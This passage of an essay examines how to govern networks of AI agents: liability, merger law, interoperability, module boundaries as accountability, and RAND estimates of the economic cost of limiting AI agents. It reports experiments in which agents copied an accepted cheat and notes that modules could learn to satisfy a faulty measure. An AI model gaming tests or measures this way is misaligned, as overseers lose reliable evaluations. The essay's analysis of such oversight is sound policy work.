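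No single developer would have built this system, so perhaps nobody would have tested it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying the safety of each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. To narrow the gap, Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve and looking for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

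Part of their argument is dated. They wrote that no single model came close to general ability and that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, meaning they usually failed at longer ones. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks. If individual models keep improving at this rate, the first general system is less likely to be a patchwork. The gap in testing would remain, because general models also work in teams.

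Drexler's own report includes a chapter on the risks of AI services. Besides the danger that services might help people build harmful agents, or start to behave like such agents themselves, he warned that they could give malicious people better tools and disrupt employment, privacy and military security. They could also please the people they harm. Elsewhere he described XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training objectives included making conversations as long as possible. A chatbot like this can stay within its task and still take up hours of a user's day. Modularity doesn't prevent this, because the service is doing what its developer wanted.

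### One accountable owner or many suppliers

If separate services can cause harm together, regulators may find it easier to deal with one owner than with many suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing responsibility through a network of agents a "problem of many hands". They note that company law already addresses this for human organisations by holding the firm liable as a single legal entity.

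Suppose a system built from ten companies' services will cause an expected $100,000 of harm, and one supplier could prevent this by spending $30,000. If the courts would divide the damages equally among the ten companies, that supplier would save only $10,000 and so has no financial reason to act. A single owner of all ten services would save the whole $100,000, so it would spend the $30,000.

A single owner can also stop every service at once and search all their records. In one of Vaid's experiments, copying of an accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when there was a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An owner could add such a note to every team's file within minutes, whereas independent suppliers would first have to agree that there was a problem.

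However, if one owner controlled all the services, a regulator would depend on that owner for most of its evidence, and one bad decision could affect every service. The argument supports making somebody responsible for the whole system, which doesn't require common ownership. The company that runs the orchestrator could be responsible for the result while still buying services and reviews from others.

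Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single general system, because regulators can set rules for exchanges they can see. For example, an agent that runs code might have to request data through a monitored gateway, and automatic "circuit breakers" might halt a market if the agents' activity suddenly jumped. Training the agents jointly would weaken these measures, which depend on the exchanges between agents being readable.

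### Mergers, open connections and liability

Merger control limits common ownership, so it mainly protects independent checks. In the discussion under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Shah said that monopolies already often want to merge, but the law stops them. Dai replied that, as he understood it, the law forbids a merger only if it may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Two monopolies in different industries don't compete, so their merger might be allowed. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would stop it, but said he would want to ask a social scientist or a lawyer.

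American case law gives Shah some support. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld an order for Procter & Gamble to give up the bleach maker Clorox. Procter & Gamble did not sell bleach, but the Court ruled against it partly because the company might have entered the market without buying Clorox. Such cases have been rare since, so Dai's doubt is reasonable too.

Dai also questioned whether the law would last. He thought countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies make the economy less efficient. If AI let merged monopolies charge each other efficient prices, that reason would weaken, and the main one left would be the public's fear of concentrated power.

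Merger control would achieve less if AI were a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that it is not, but also sets out the opposing case, which rests on the high cost of training a leading model compared with using it, and on the feedback loop between use and data that Hadfield and Koh described. If the opposing case is right, blocking mergers may only delay concentration. Merger control also does not stop a model maker from building its own applications, or separate companies from training their services together.

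Governments could instead require interoperability, so that companies must let other firms' services connect to theirs. A customer could then replace a service it distrusts, or add a critic from another company. But Tomašev and colleagues regard standard protocols as a critical step towards a patchwork AGI. They warn that if connecting agents becomes nearly free, networks may grow faster than the safety measures around them. An interoperability rule would therefore improve safety more if it also required readable messages and records of who sent them.

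Liability could encourage or discourage modularity. A company liable for an orchestrator's results will want to know what each service does, so it may insist on readable boundaries between services. It may also decide to buy the services outright, since it bears the risk anyway. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking every agent to a legal owner and using insurance premiums to reward safer designs. They fear that without such a reward, safer agents will lose customers because safety checks take time and computation. An insurer could, for instance, charge more for jointly trained services that nobody can inspect.

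### Boundaries inside a single system

None of these policies keeps the internals of a jointly trained system readable unless regulators or insurers demand it. *Alignment as Institutional Design*, published in April 2026, proposes that developers use module boundaries to align the system, treating them rather like property rights. Because each module has its own parameters and competes for computing resources, developers can trace a failure to one module and reduce its share of those resources. If all the modules drew on the same parameters and resources, developers couldn't tell which one had caused the failure.

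The five modules handle exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. The rules module penalizes unchecked exploration. Keeping reasoning separate from knowledge lets the system detect an inference that conflicts with a stored fact. According to the proposal, a merged module could not do this. People have to choose the modules, because competition among modules cannot determine which modules should compete.

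This proposal could preserve some accountability even if the modules are technically integrated. But modules earn resources by scoring well, and Vaid's experiments show how badly that can go when the test is faulty. A module that learned to satisfy a bad measure would receive more computing power. The proposal aims only to make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable. Ngo's objection that boundaries drawn by people may reduce performance also applies. If they do, competitors have a reason to drop them.

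### The price of restraint

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates the cost of a much stricter policy than modularity. It compares two hypothetical economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and their numbers can grow with the supply of computing power.

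Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme simulations raise that figure. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be about 1.7 times as large.

Sytsma also calculated that Tool World would have to offer other benefits, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for the lost output. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner. If the danger is great, a fairly small reduction in risk could be enough. For example, if a catastrophe would cost the equivalent of 50 years' GDP, reducing its probability by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points would make Tool World worth choosing.

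The estimate probably exaggerates what Tool World would give up by 2045, because the model assumes that Agent World's AI systems are safe, can fully substitute for people and cause no disruption as they spread. More importantly, Tool World forbids AI from replacing workers, but Drexler's services could replace them. A million bounded services running without human help would belong in Agent World. Sytsma's figures therefore measure the loss from keeping people in every job, and the loss from modularity could be far smaller.

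Requiring developers to split up work among AI agents could still be expensive in some industries. Sytsma's results depended most on the assumption about how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested used more tokens than a single agent, so a rule requiring such teams would leave developers with fewer AI workers for the same money. A rule that let developers use cheap helpers, as Gu and Lin did, might cost them very little.
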